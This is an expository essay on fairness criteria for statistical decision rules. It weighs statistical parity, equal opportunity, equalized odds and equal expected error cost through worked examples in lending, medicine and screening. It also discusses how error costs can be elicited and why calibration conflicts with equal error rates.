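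Group-specific payoffs can also produce a familiar criterion. Ben-Porat and colleagues obtain equal opportunity without a claim differentiator by assuming that a loan is worth 1/π_a to a creditworthy member of group a, and nothing to anyone else. The group's average payoff is then

π_a·(1 − FNR_a)·(1/π_a) = 1 − FNR_a

so equal averages mean equal false negative rates. Dividing by π_a sets the highest average that each group could reach to 1, a rescaling that economists call relative welfare. Taken literally, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, it says that a loan is worth 2 to a creditworthy applicant from A and 5 to one from B. It is hard to believe that borrowers value loans this way. The claim differentiator gives the same constraint with more plausible payoffs.

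### A positive decision can harm the person who receives it

Statistical parity assumes that D = 1 is worth the same to everybody. Baumann and colleagues test this with a new cancer drug. The drug cures every patient, but some of them suffer side effects that need a year of further treatment. Let Y = 1 if the patient would have no side effects. The payoffs are measured in years of healthy life:

| | No side effects (Y = 1) | Side effects (Y = 0) |
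|---|---|---|
| Drug (D = 1) | v11 = 0 | v10 = −0.8 |
| No drug (D = 0) | v01 = −0.4 | v00 = −0.4 |

Each error lowers a patient's utility by 0.4, so patients benefit from the drug only if their chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. The hospital uses the same threshold because treating side effects is expensive. Members of the minority are more likely to have side effects, so fewer of them get the drug.

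One can easily argue for statistical parity here: both groups should have the same chance of treatment, because the risk of side effects has no bearing on how much someone deserves to be free of cancer. But this argument concerns people's claims to treatment and doesn't establish whether the extra treatments would help.

To see what they would do, suppose that every patient has either a 70% or a 30% chance of avoiding side effects. The drug has an expected payoff of −0.24 for patients with a 70% chance and −0.56 for those with a 30% chance, compared with −0.4 for going without. In the majority 80% of patients have the better chance, and in the minority 40% do. The average payoffs are then:

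| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own rule (treats 80% and 40%) | −0.272 | −0.336 |
| Parity, treating 80% of each group | −0.272 | −0.400 |
| Parity, treating 60% of each group | −0.304 | −0.368 |
| Parity, treating 40% of each group | −0.336 | −0.336 |

Treating 60% of each group makes both worse off, because some majority patients lose a drug that would probably have helped them and some minority patients get one that will probably hurt them. The welfare gap between the groups does not change. Treating 80% leaves the minority no better off on average than if the drug did not exist. Only the lowest rate removes the gap, and it does so entirely by withholding the drug from majority patients.

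Baumann and colleagues instead recommend making the worst-off group as well off as possible. With these numbers, the hospital's own rule already does that, since it treats exactly those minority patients who can expect to benefit. The remaining gap exists because the drug suits the minority less well. Baumann and colleagues attribute this poorer fit to clinical trials that did not represent the minority properly, and no rule for handing out the drug can correct it.

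Whether more positive decisions help a group therefore depends on who the additional recipients would be. In Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example, borrowing is better than a refusal for anyone with more than a 20% chance of repaying, so a constraint that leads the bank to accept applicants with a 60% chance would help them. But Ben-Porat and colleagues cite a result by Liu and others (2018) that statistical parity and equal opportunity can both force a bank to lend to members of the disadvantaged group who are likely to default, which lowers the group's average credit score over time.

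### When a constraint harms the group it is meant to protect

A constraint can also backfire when everyone wants a positive decision. Ben-Porat and colleagues consider a regulator who imposes a fairness constraint on a bank that maximises revenue. The regulator does not know how much borrowers value a loan, so has to assume payoffs, which may be wrong.

In their main example, every applicant values a loan equally. The bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default, so it lends when the chance of repayment is above 2/3. With 2,100 applicants in each group, their figures work out as follows:

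| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of repayment | 1,400 at 75%, 700 at 25% | 700 at 100%, 1,400 at 0% |
| Loans without a constraint | 1,400 | 700 |
| False negative rate without a constraint | 1/7 | 0 |
| Loans under equal opportunity | 1,400 | 600 |

The disadvantaged group receives half as many loans, but its false negative rate is lower because the bank can identify its creditworthy members perfectly. It is therefore the favoured group by the standard of equal opportunity. The bank can comply by lending to the other 700 members of the advantaged group, at a cost of 875, or by refusing 100 reliable borrowers in the disadvantaged group, at a cost of 100. It refuses the 100 borrowers, and the share of the disadvantaged group with a loan falls from 1/3 to 2/7.

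*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar case in diabetes screening. A screening programme could achieve a false negative rate of 0.7% for both white and Asian patients by screening white patients with a risk above 0.9% and Asian patients with a risk above 2.5%. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then not be screened, while a white patient with a 1% risk would be. The paper points out that this harms people in both groups, since some white patients would be screened despite a relatively low risk.

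Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that equalising welfare itself cannot harm the disadvantaged group in this way if the regulator uses the correct payoffs. For each group, the bank's revenue is highest at the level of welfare that results from its unconstrained choice, and falls on either side. If both groups must have the same level, the most profitable one lies between those two levels. The disadvantaged group's welfare therefore rises or stays the same, and everybody in that group who would have received a loan without the constraint still gets one.

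The result holds even if the regulator assumes the wrong payoffs, as long as the assumed and actual payoffs agree on which group is worse off before the constraint. The bank then only ever adds loans to the disadvantaged group, and no added loan makes its recipient worse off in expectation. Equal opportunity failed in the example because the wrong group was treated as disadvantaged. Ben-Porat and colleagues also give a way to check that the regulator has the right group. If every assumed payoff is within a factor α of the actual one, it is enough that the assumed welfare of one group is more than α² times that of the other. For payoffs that could be off by a factor of 1.2, a ratio above 1.44 is enough.

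This guarantee does not ensure that the constraint helps the disadvantaged group. Since everyone in the example values a loan equally, the correct constraint is statistical parity. The bank could satisfy it by lending to 700 more members of the disadvantaged group, but all of them would default. The bank loses far less by refusing 700 members of the advantaged group, who each earn it only 0.25 on average. Both groups then have 700 loans, and the constraint has neither harmed nor helped the disadvantaged group.

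The guarantee for a regulator with the wrong payoffs also requires that no applicant has a negative expected utility from a positive decision. Ben-Porat and colleagues think this is reasonable for loans, because nobody would apply for one that they expected to make them worse off. They add that allowing negative expected utilities would not change their results, but the cancer drug is a counterexample. A regulator who assumes that everyone benefits equally from the drug correctly identifies the minority as the disadvantaged group and imposes statistical parity. If the hospital gains as much from treating a patient with a 70% chance as it loses on one with a 30% chance, its best response is to treat 80% of each group, which is the worst of the options for the minority.

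Equalising welfare at least compares favourably with forbidding the decision-maker to use group membership. An appendix to the 2019 version of *Protecting the Protected Group* gives an example in which the same information is a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other. Having children, for instance, goes with longer working hours among men and shorter ones among women. In each group, half of the applicants have a 2/3 chance of repaying and the other half a 1/3 chance. A bank that requires a 3/5 chance of repayment lends to half of each group if it can use group membership. If it can't, every applicant appears to have a 1/2 chance, so it lends to nobody, which leaves both groups and the bank worse off.

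### Small gaps in rates and large gaps in welfare

Fadina and Schmidt call a decision rule ε-fair if the distance between the two groups' probabilities is at most ε, and they argue that such a rule can be "maximally unfair" in terms of utility.

They base this on the result, mentioned earlier, that a suitable payoff matrix can turn any such gap into an arbitrarily large disadvantage. Suppose a correct D = 1 is 0.1 percentage points more likely for the standard group than for the protected group. Setting v11 to a million and the other three payoffs to zero then gives the protected group a disadvantage of 1,000.

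But this is only a thousandth of what a correct positive decision is worth, so "maximally unfair" is an overstatement. The construction is better understood as a reason not to choose ε without looking at the payoffs.

Rare conditions are a more serious problem. Suppose that 1% of each group has a disease, and that a clinic treats every case in one group but only half of the cases in the other. The probability that a member has the disease and is treated is then 1% in the first group and 0.5% in the second. Fadina and Schmidt use joint probabilities of this kind, and a tolerance of one percentage point on them would allow the difference. The same tolerance on false negative rates would not, because those rates differ by 50 points. If the disease is deadly and a missed case lowers utility by 1,000 units, the second group loses an average of 5 units per member, and all of that loss falls on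 one person in 200.

Their own data examples illustrate a different problem. Equality in one rate is weak evidence about the others. The college example satisfied statistical parity, yet the protected group received $27,200 less per applicant. If students who drop out are also left with $60,000 of debt, the difference grows to $36,800. Neither figure shows that small gaps can have large effects, because the shares of applicants who complete a degree, 72% and 56%, differ by 16 percentage points.

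The mortgage example comes closer. The share of applicants who get a mortgage and repay it is 76% in the standard group and 72% in the protected group, and the average payoffs are 280,000 and 274,000. The difference of 6,000 is about 2% of the average payoff, but almost 7% of what the standard group gains from the bank's lending, because a refusal is already worth 190,000.

If the payoffs are roughly known, one can bound the protected group's disadvantage in advance. The general bound is 3εK, where K is the largest of the relevant differences between payoffs. In the college example with debt, K is $230,000 and ε is 0.16, so the bound is $110,400, three times the actual difference. Fadina and Schmidt leave out the factor of 3 and get exactly $36,800, which is correct here only because two of the three terms in the sum are zero.

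They also offer a tighter bound for groups with equal predictive values for both decisions. If the groups' shares of D = 1 differ by at most ε, the disadvantage is at most (1 + 2Γ)·ε·K, where Γ is either the share of people with Y = 1 among those who receive D = 1 or the share with Y = 0 among those who receive D = 0, whichever is larger. They recommend this bound especially when Γ is small, but a small Γ means that most decisions are wrong. When Γ is 0.9, the bound is 2.8εK, which is hardly an improvement.

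Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, so Fadina and Schmidt calculate the largest disadvantage compatible with the data by combining the highest plausible rates for the standard group with the lowest plausible rates for the protected group. If the shares of 72% and 56% in the college example could each be off by two percentage points, the disadvantage without debt could be as high as $34,000 instead of $27,200. Small groups have wider margins of error, so an auditor is least able to rule out a large disadvantage when the protected group is small.

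## Where the cost figures come from

Applying the constraint to a real clinic or bank requires numbers for the costs of errors. If both groups have the same payoff matrix, equal expected error cost requires only the ratio c_FN/c_FP, because doubling both costs doubles both groups' losses. If the costs differ between groups, the constraint involves four costs and depends on how bad an error is for a member of A compared with a member of B. Equal total utility also requires v11 − v00, which does not affect any decision and so is even harder to infer from what people do.

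### What a threshold reveals

The cheapest evidence about costs is how people already decide. Someone who treats patients whenever the probability of illness exceeds p* acts as if

c_FN/c_FP = (1 − p*)/p*

which is the threshold formula solved for the ratio of costs. A doctor with a threshold of 20% therefore acts as if a missed case were four times as bad as a useless treatment. This inference requires accurate probabilities and enough treatment for everyone. A hospital with too few beds will have a higher threshold, whatever it thinks about the two errors.

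The ratio also reflects the interests of whoever sets the threshold. Elkan's bank lends when the chance of repayment is at least 5/6, which implies that a default is five times as bad for the bank as refusing a good customer. In Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example, a borrower loses 120,000 from a wrongful refusal and 30,000 from a loan that ends in default, so the refusal is four times as bad for the borrower. Using the bank's ratio in a constraint meant to protect such borrowers would misjudge the relative harm of the two errors by a factor of 20. Gupta and colleagues therefore keep the two sets of utilities separate and recommend measuring both empirically.

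### Comparing one person's loss with another's

Observing the choices that decision subjects make for themselves gives the ratio of costs for the right people, but not the size of those costs. In the earlier example, costs of 4 and 1 for the office workers and 8 and 1 for the day labourers led to average losses of 0.30 and 0.50. Costs of 4 and 0.5 would give the labourers the same threshold of 1/9, and so the same choices, but an average loss of only 0.25. They would then be better served than the office workers instead of worse.

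A person's choices cannot show how large their loss is compared with someone else's, because multiplying all of that person's utilities by a positive number changes none of their choices. This is the problem of interpersonal comparability. Comparing expected error costs between groups requires a common unit of utility, and comparing total utilities also requires a common zero point. Equalized odds doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that each type of error is equally bad in both groups, and that assumption is a comparison between people.

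Money is a flawed common unit for comparing harm between people. A labourer may offer less than an office worker to avoid a missed diagnosis because the labourer is poorer, not because the illness would hurt less. Payoffs can instead be rescaled so that each person's best outcome is 1 and worst is 0. With costs of 8 and 1 and the payoffs of the original treatment example, the labourers' payoffs span 9 units and the office workers' span 5. After rescaling, the average loss is 0.056 for labourers and 0.060 for office workers, so the labourers seem slightly better served, but the rescaling has removed most of the effect of having no sick pay.

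Fadina and Schmidt treat their utilities as "common benchmark valuations" that a group-level assessment applies to everybody. They don't claim that everyone experiences an outcome in the same way. This is a reasonable convention, like counting a year of healthy life equally whoever lives it, but it relies on a moral decision rather than measurement to compare utilities between people. They note that allowing for individual differences would require more data and assumptions about how to elicit utilities. They add that if average utilities then differed between groups, their results might need to be reformulated.

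### Recovering weights from pairwise comparisons

Many people would struggle to put a number on the cost of a false negative, but could say which of two decision systems they prefer. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, infer the weights from such comparisons. They assume that the respondent, who could be an expert or a whole population of users, judges systems by a formula. For two groups and yes-or-no decisions, it is

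(1 − λ)·(a₁·FNR + a₂·FPR) + λ·(b₁·|ΔFNR| + b₂·|ΔFPR|)

A lower value is better. FNR and FPR are the error rates of the whole population. a₁ and a₂ weight the errors, b₁ and b₂ weight the gaps between groups, and λ sets how much the gaps matter relative to the errors.

The questioning starts with pairs of systems that have no gaps between groups, so only a₁ and a₂ matter. Someone who prefers a system with an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 40% to one with 20% for both must weight the FNR more than twice as heavily as the FPR. Further questions narrow the range of possible ratios by binary search.

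To find the weights on gaps, the method gives everyone in group B the same decision and varies the error rates of A. If all of B receives D = 1, B has an FNR of 0 and an FPR of 1, so A's FNR cannot be lower and its FPR cannot be higher. The direction of each gap is therefore known, which removes the absolute values and makes the formula linear in A's error rates, so the same search works again. Repeating the search with D = 0 for all of B gives a second equation. Together with a₁ and a₂, the two results determine b₁ and b₂ up to scale. A final search finds λ by giving B random decisions and A higher error rates than B's.

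For m groups and q error rates (q is 2 for yes-or-no decisions), the number of questions grows in proportion to

- q·log(1/η) for the weights on errors
- [m(m − 1)/2]·q·log(1/η) for the weights on gaps
- log(1/η) for λ

where η is the precision of the search. In their experiments, Hiranandani and colleagues use 1 + m(m − 1) searches of 16(q − 1)·log(1.57/η) questions each, plus 4·log(1/η) questions for λ. With base-2 logarithms, as is usual for binary search, and η = 0.001, this comes to about 550 questions for two groups and yes-or-no decisions. Three groups and three possible decisions would require about 6,000. The method repeats each search four times, which is unnecessary with only two error rates, so about 170 questions would be enough in the simplest case.

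Hiranandani and colleagues recovered the weights accurately from simulated respondents. They then used the recovered formulas to rank 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets. These rankings matched the respondents' own almost perfectly, and more closely than rankings based on standard measures such as accuracy. Their guarantee holds if respondents make mistakes only when two classifiers are almost equally good, but a tired person might also make mistakes in easy comparisons.

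*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) provides some evidence from real people. It estimated the weights that ten subjects put on true positives and true negatives, but not on group gaps. One subject's weights were 0.875 and 0.125, a ratio of 7 to 1, and another's were 0.672 and 0.328, about 2 to 1. For nine of the ten subjects, the weights correctly predicted more than 85% of 15 further choices.

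The weights apply to rates, so they must be converted before they can serve as error costs. The ratio a₁/a₂ corresponds to π·c_FN / ((1 − π)·c_FP). A weight ratio of 4 to 1 therefore implies a cost ratio of 4 to 1 if half the population is ill, but 16 to 1 if a fifth is. The method also recovers only the direction of the weights, not their size, so its results can't be used to compare how much different respondents care.

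The formula also cannot express the constraint derived from payoffs, because it adds the absolute values of the two gaps, so they can never offset each other. Suppose half of each group is ill, and a false negative causes a loss of 4 and a false positive a loss of 1. If one group's FNR is 5 points lower than the other's and its FPR is 20 points higher, the two groups have the same average loss, but the formula penalises both gaps. Someone who judges fairness by average losses would therefore give answers that no choice of weights can fit.

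### Asking people about the two errors

Health researchers have measured what potential patients think of the two errors with discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical options with different features. For *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,018 people in the UK. In each of nine questions, respondents chose between two screening programmes and no screening. The descriptions gave the lifetime results for 1,000 people, including deaths, missed cancers and false alarms.

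A statistical model then estimated how much each feature influenced the choices. One more missed cancer per 1,000 people lowered a programme's score by 0.022, and one more false alarm lowered it by 0.002. A missed cancer therefore counted about 11 times as much as a false alarm (between 9 and 15 times, given the rounding). Because the survey used numbers of people rather than error rates, this ratio needs no correction for the base rate.

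The full cost of a false negative is higher than 0.022. The survey treated deaths as a separate feature, so this figure covers only the harm of a missed cancer when the number of deaths stays the same. The survey even counted the option of no screening as having no false negatives, because nobody received a falsely reassuring result. In the larger of the survey's two samples, a death lowered the score by 0.270. If one missed cancer in five led to a death that detection would have prevented, the cost of a false negative would rise to 0.076, or 38 times that of a false alarm.

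In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to 250 women in England and Wales. To avoid one death from ovarian cancer, the women would accept 205 more false positives or 2.59 more false negatives per 10,000 people screened. They therefore treated one false negative as being as bad as about 79 false positives. For a disease that affects 5% of each group, a one-point gap in FNR would offset a 0.6-point gap in FPR at a ratio of 11, and a 4.2-point gap at a ratio of 79.

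Part of this difference may come from the questionnaires. Dennison and colleagues described programmes with up to 50 missed cancers and 500 false alarms, a ratio of 1 to 10. Hall and colleagues described up to 20 missed cancers and 4,000 false alarms, a ratio of 1 to 200. If respondents judge a number by how it compares with the others they have seen, each false alarm will seem less important when the questions mention thousands of them. The harm described doesn't explain the difference, because Hall and colleagues told the women that about 3% of false alarms lead to unnecessary surgery, which should make false alarms seem worse.

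Averages also hide disagreement. About two thirds of Dennison and colleagues' respondents cared mainly about preventing deaths, and their model predicts that this group would probably accept screening that brought only harms. Only about a quarter clearly traded benefits against harms. The researchers analysed the two samples separately because the scale of the answers seemed to differ. In such models, all the coefficients are larger if people answer more consistently, so a large coefficient may reflect either strong feelings or consistent answers. This scale cancels out in ratios of coefficients from the same sample, but it still affects comparisons of the size of a loss between samples.

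The answers can also depend on who is asked. In *Preferences of Pregnant Women and Healthcare Professionals on First‐Trimester Ultrasound Screening*, pregnant women gave almost equal importance to sensitivity (1 − FNR) and the false positive rate, whereas sensitivity was about 15% more important to doctors and primary care staff. The gap is small, but a constraint based on the professionals' answers would still use their costs when it should use the women's.

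### Asking people what equality is worth

Surveys can also ask people to weigh harms to others. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) asked Finnish respondents to judge passenger screening that correctly flagged between 0 and 4 people and falsely flagged between 1 and 30. In such surveys, the respondent decides how to compare harms to different people.

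Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Fair*, do the same for groups. Their example is a programme that pays for rides to court, since missing a court date can lead to jail. Using records from a public defender's office in California, they estimate that if the programme spent $50,000 a year wherever it prevented the most missed dates, it would spend $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse.

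In the survey, 297 Americans chose among five ways of dividing a fixed budget between Black and white residents of a hypothetical place. The two groups were equal in size, but Black residents lived farther from court on average. Each option produced as many court appearances as possible for its division of the money. One led to the most appearances overall, and another spent equally on both groups. Respondents saw the options in either ascending or descending order, to reduce the influence of whichever came first.

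The vast majority were willing to give up some appearances to spend more on Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans preferred roughly equal spending, but opinions within each party varied widely. An earlier version, *Learning to be Fair* (2021), found the same pattern among 136 respondents who chose how to divide rides rather than money. As *Designing Equitable Algorithms* says of a similar poll, such preferences are only one input into a policy decision.

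Chohlas-Wood and colleagues turn the preferences into a decision rule by maximising

average benefit − Σ λ_g·|s_g − s|

where s_g is average spending on group g, s is average spending on everyone, and λ_g is the price of inequality. The unknowns are the probabilities of each action for each type of person. The benefit, the spending and the budget limit are all linear in these probabilities, but the absolute value is not. They therefore replace it with a new variable w_g and require −w_g ≤ s_g − s ≤ w_g. A larger w_g lowers the total, so the best solution makes it exactly as large as the gap. This gives a linear program, which took one or two seconds to solve for 1,000 types of people, 10 groups and five possible actions.

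If s_g stood for a group's average loss from errors, the same program could penalise differences in that loss between groups. It would then need values for the losses that errors cause, as well as λ_g. The survey helps with λ_g, but it doesn't measure how bad a missed court date is for a client.

### When the true state stays unknown

Even with agreed costs, the constraint requires error rates, which a lender cannot calculate without knowing how many refused applicants would have repaid. In Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example, with 1,000 applicants per group, the records leave these possibilities open:

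| | Standard group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and repaid | 760 | 720 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 40 | 80 |
| Refused, true state unknown | 200 | 200 |
| False negative rate | 0% to 21% | 0% to 22% |
| False positive rate | 17% to 100% | 29% to 100% |
| Expected error cost | 1,200 to 25,200 | 2,400 to 26,400 |

The false positive rate is uncertain too, because its denominator includes refused applicants who would have defaulted. Either group could lose far more from errors than the other.

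Fadina and Schmidt's assumption that every refused applicant has the same payoff, v0, gets round this. In this "reduced setting", as they call it, a group's expected utility is

E[V] = v0 + (v10 − v0)·P(D = 1) + (v11 − v10)·P(D = 1, Y = 1)

A lender can observe both probabilities, so the difference of 6,000 between the groups in the mortgage example does not depend on whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Fadina and Schmidt also show that the groups have equal expected utility if they have the same acceptance rate and the same repayment rate among accepted applicants, both of which a lender can check from its records.

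This approach assumes that a refusal is equally good or bad whoever is refused. That is plausible for the lender, which keeps its money in every case, but less so for applicants. Fadina and Schmidt themselves suggest that someone capable of finishing college may have better prospects elsewhere after a rejection than someone who would have dropped out.

The reduced setting also provides no separate measure of error costs. These are losses relative to perfect decisions, and calculating what perfect decisions would have achieved requires knowing how many applicants were creditworthy. The 6,000 figure therefore combines the effects of the bank's mistakes with any difference in base rates. A regulator who wants equal expected error cost, or equalized odds, still needs to know how many of the refused applicants were creditworthy.

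The bank can estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid by accepting some of them at random. If it lent to 50 of the 200 refused applicants in the protected group and 30 repaid, it could estimate that 120 of the 200 were creditworthy, which implies a false negative rate of 14% for its usual rule. To learn this, the bank would have to accept 20 defaults, which in the mortgage example would harm the borrowers too.

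In *Learning to be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also consider learning from experiments. They find that a preference for equal spending may require hardly any additional data, because spending can be calculated from the decision rule itself. Expected error cost lacks this advantage, because the gap between groups depends on the unknown outcomes that the experiment is meant to reveal.

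## Calibrated scores and equal expected cost

Even with agreed costs and known error rates, a constraint on errors can conflict with the requirement that scores be calibrated. Many tools, including COMPAS, give users a score and not just a yes-or-no recommendation, and a score that doesn't match actual frequencies misleads the people who rely on it. When base rates differ, only perfect scores can satisfy both calibration and equalized odds. A single constraint on expected cost is less demanding, and calibrated scores can often satisfy it.

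### Error rates for a score

A score s of 0.6 is neither right nor wrong about a single patient, so it is not a false positive or a false negative in the ordinary sense. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, therefore define generalised error rates, which are averages of the score:

FPR = E[s | Y = 0] and FNR = E[1 − s | Y = 1]

The first is the average score of healthy people, and the second is 1 minus the average score of ill people. If every score is 0 or 1, these are the ordinary error rates.

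Calibration ties the two together. Among people with score s, a share s is ill and a share 1 − s is healthy. The healthy ones add (1 − s)·s to the group's false positives, and the ill ones add s·(1 − s) to its false negatives, which is the same amount. Averaging over the whole group gives

(1 − π)·FPR = E[s(1 − s)] = π·FNR

and therefore

FNR = ((1 − π)/π)·FPR

The middle term, E[s(1 − s)], is also the mean squared error of a calibrated score, the average of (Y − s)². For the clinic that knew every patient's accurate probability of illness, the numbers are:

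| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Scores | 200 at 0.1, 800 at 0.6 | 800 at 0.1, 200 at 0.6 | 900 at 0.15, 100 at 0.65 |
| Mean squared error | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.1375 |
| Generalised FPR | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Generalised FNR | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

### Two lines that meet only at perfect prediction

On a graph with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the FNR on the vertical axis, all calibrated scores for a group lie on a straight line from the origin, where prediction is perfect. The line for group A has a slope of 1 because half of its members are ill. The line for B and C has a slope of 4 because a fifth of the members of each group are ill. Less informative scores lie farther from the origin, and each line ends at the worst calibrated score, which gives everyone the group's base rate. This endpoint is (0.5, 0.5) for A and (0.2, 0.8) for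 B and C.

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, but lines with different slopes share only the origin. Calibrated scores for groups with different base rates can therefore satisfy equalized odds only if they are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues first proved this, and Pleiss and colleagues use the two lines to give a short proof.

Full calibration isn't even necessary for the conflict. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem and other Fairness Impossibility Results*, show that it arises whenever the average score in each group equals the base rate. Let m₁ be the average score of ill people and m₀ that of healthy people, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Then

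π = π·m₁ + (1 − π)·m₀

in each group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

(π_A − π_B)·(1 − m₁ + m₀) = 0

If the base rates differ, m₁ must equal m₀ + 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every ill person must have a score of 1 and every healthy person a score of 0. A lender therefore can't avoid the conflict by using a score that is badly calibrated for individuals but right on average.

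Chouldechova's version concerns yes-or-no decisions. It follows from a formula in which PPV is the positive predictive value:

FPR = (π/(1 − π))·((1 − PPV)/PPV)·(1 − FNR)

If A and B both have a predictive value of 80% and an FNR of 20%, their FPRs must differ. The formula gives an FPR of 20% in A and 5% in B.

Decisions allow a third exception besides equal base rates and perfect prediction, which people often call the only two. A test that misses 10% of ill people in each group and never flags a healthy person has equal error rates and a positive predictive value of 100% in both groups. It fails the stricter requirement that a negative result also imply the same chance of illness in both groups, because 9% of people told "don't treat" would be ill in A and 2% in B.

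Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They find that many models can equalise predictive values and both error rates to within a small tolerance, even when base rates differ moderately. For example, with base rates of 30% and 25%, a predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups would give false positive rates of 8.6% and 6.7%, a gap that few people would find troubling.

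How much a tolerance helps depends on its size relative to the difference in base rates. Suppose the average scores of ill people may differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups, and likewise for healthy people. If base rates differ by 30 points, Matsui Smola and Smola's approximate version of the theorem shows that calibrated scores can meet this tolerance only if their mean squared error is at most 0.083 in each group, which is below the clinic's 0.21 and 0.12. If base rates differ by only 5 points, the theorem sets no limit on the error.

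### A single cost constraint

Pleiss and colleagues then replace equalized odds with one equation. Each group has a cost

a·FPR + b·FNR

and the two groups' costs must be equal. The weights a and b cannot be negative or both be zero, but they may depend on the group. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives equal false positive rates, while a = (1 − π)·c_FP and b = π·c_FN give equal expected error cost.

On the graph, the points where a group has a given cost form a line that slopes downwards, or is horizontal or vertical if one weight is zero. This line crosses the group's line of calibrated scores at most once. The two groups can therefore have the same cost at different points, which equalized odds does not allow.

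Expected error cost takes an especially simple form here. For a calibrated score, π·FNR and (1 − π)·FPR are both equal to the mean squared error, so the cost is

(c_FN + c_FP)·E[s(1 − s)]

If both groups have the same payoffs, equal expected error cost means equal mean squared error. The ratio of the two costs, which is hard to estimate from surveys, makes no difference.

This simplification also shows that a theorem in the paper has an exception. Pleiss and colleagues state that if calibrated scores satisfy two different cost constraints and base rates differ, the scores must be perfect, because, they argue, two constraints and two calibration conditions make four independent equations for four error rates. The argument holds when the two constraints are equal FPR and equal FNR. But for calibrated scores, equal expected error cost with costs of 4 and 1 is the same condition as equal expected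 error cost with costs of 1 and 1, so imperfect scores can satisfy both.

### Withholding information from the better-served group

A solution on the graph may still be impossible to achieve. If nobody can improve either group's score without more data, the only way to equalise costs is to make the score worse for the group with the lower cost. The worst calibrated score gives everyone in that group the group's base rate. The constraint is therefore feasible only if the higher-cost group's cost is no greater than the cost the lower-cost group would have under that score.

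The clinic fails this test. With costs of 4 and 1, the generalised cost is 5 × 0.21 = 1.05 in A and 5 × 0.12 = 0.60 in B. Giving everyone in B a score of 0.2 would raise B's cost only to 0.80, which is still below A's. Requiring equal FPR or equal FNR instead would not help, because neither is feasible with these scores.

When the constraint is feasible, Pleiss and colleagues satisfy it by withholding information at random. Each member of the better-served group keeps their score with probability 1 − α and otherwise receives the group's base rate. The required probability is

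α = (higher cost − lower cost) / (cost of the uninformative score − lower cost)

where the uninformative score is that of the better-served group. Take a better test, which gives everybody a score of either 0 or 0.8:

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 375 at 0, 625 at 0.8 | 750 at 0, 250 at 0.8 | 375 at 0, 500 at 0.2, 125 at 0.8 |
| Generalised FPR | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
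| Generalised FNR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Generalised expected error cost | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Here α is (0.50 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.5, so half of group B, chosen at random, loses its test results. The scores remain calibrated because a fifth of the randomly chosen half is ill. But the false negative rates, which were equal before, are now 0.20 and 0.50.

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets that were standard at the time. When predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, they could equalise false negative rates between men and women, but the gap in false positive rates grew. When predicting heart disease in middle-aged and older adults, they gave a false negative three times the weight of a false positive. The two groups' costs were already almost equal, so the method changed little. This was the only one of the three cases in which the method seemed viable.

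On COMPAS, equalising false positive rates for Black and white defendants turned out to be infeasible. With ProPublica's base rates, a calibrated score for white defendants can have a generalised false positive rate of at most 0.39, their base rate. To match even that maximum, a calibrated score for Black defendants would need a mean squared error of no more than 0.19, whereas giving them all the same score would result in an error of 0.25.

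The remedy did not satisfy its inventors, because it equalises costs only by making predictions worse for one group, with no gain for the other. It also chooses at random whose information to withhold, which is hard to defend to a patient or a defendant. The inventors prove that no calibrated alternative can satisfy the constraint with lower error rates, though another method might spread the loss more evenly. They suggest choosing either calibration or equal error rates in most cases, and collecting better data on the group with the higher cost.

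A further objection is that the generalised rates give the expected cost of treating a patient with a score of 0.8 with a probability of 80%. A doctor maximising expected utility with a threshold of 0.2 would instead treat everyone with that score. In the last example, equalising the generalised costs makes the actual losses from errors much less equal. Before any withholding, the actual loss would be 0.125 per member in A and 0.05 in B. Withholding would raise the loss in B to 0.425, more than three times the loss in A.

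Two groups can also have equal costs when Pleiss and colleagues' constraint is infeasible. It was infeasible with the clinic's original scores, yet the clinic's actual decisions had a cost of exactly 0.40 per member in both A and B.

### Separating the score from the decision

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) use this difference between scores and decisions. They require the score to be calibrated within each group, but apply equalized odds only to the decisions made with it. Their user minimises expected cost and so says yes whenever the score is at least the decision threshold p*. Because the score is calibrated for both groups, the user has no reason to apply different thresholds, even if they can see each person's group.

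The impossibility results don't rule this out, because they require a single output to satisfy both criteria. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a set of decisions can come from a calibrated score with threshold p* exactly when, in each group,

P(Y = 1 | D = 1) ≥ p* and P(Y = 1 | D = 0) < p*

These are essentially the conditions under which people have reason to follow a recommendation. If they hold, one can score everyone with D = 1 by their group's predictive value, and everyone with D = 0 by the share of their group's D = 0 members who are ill.

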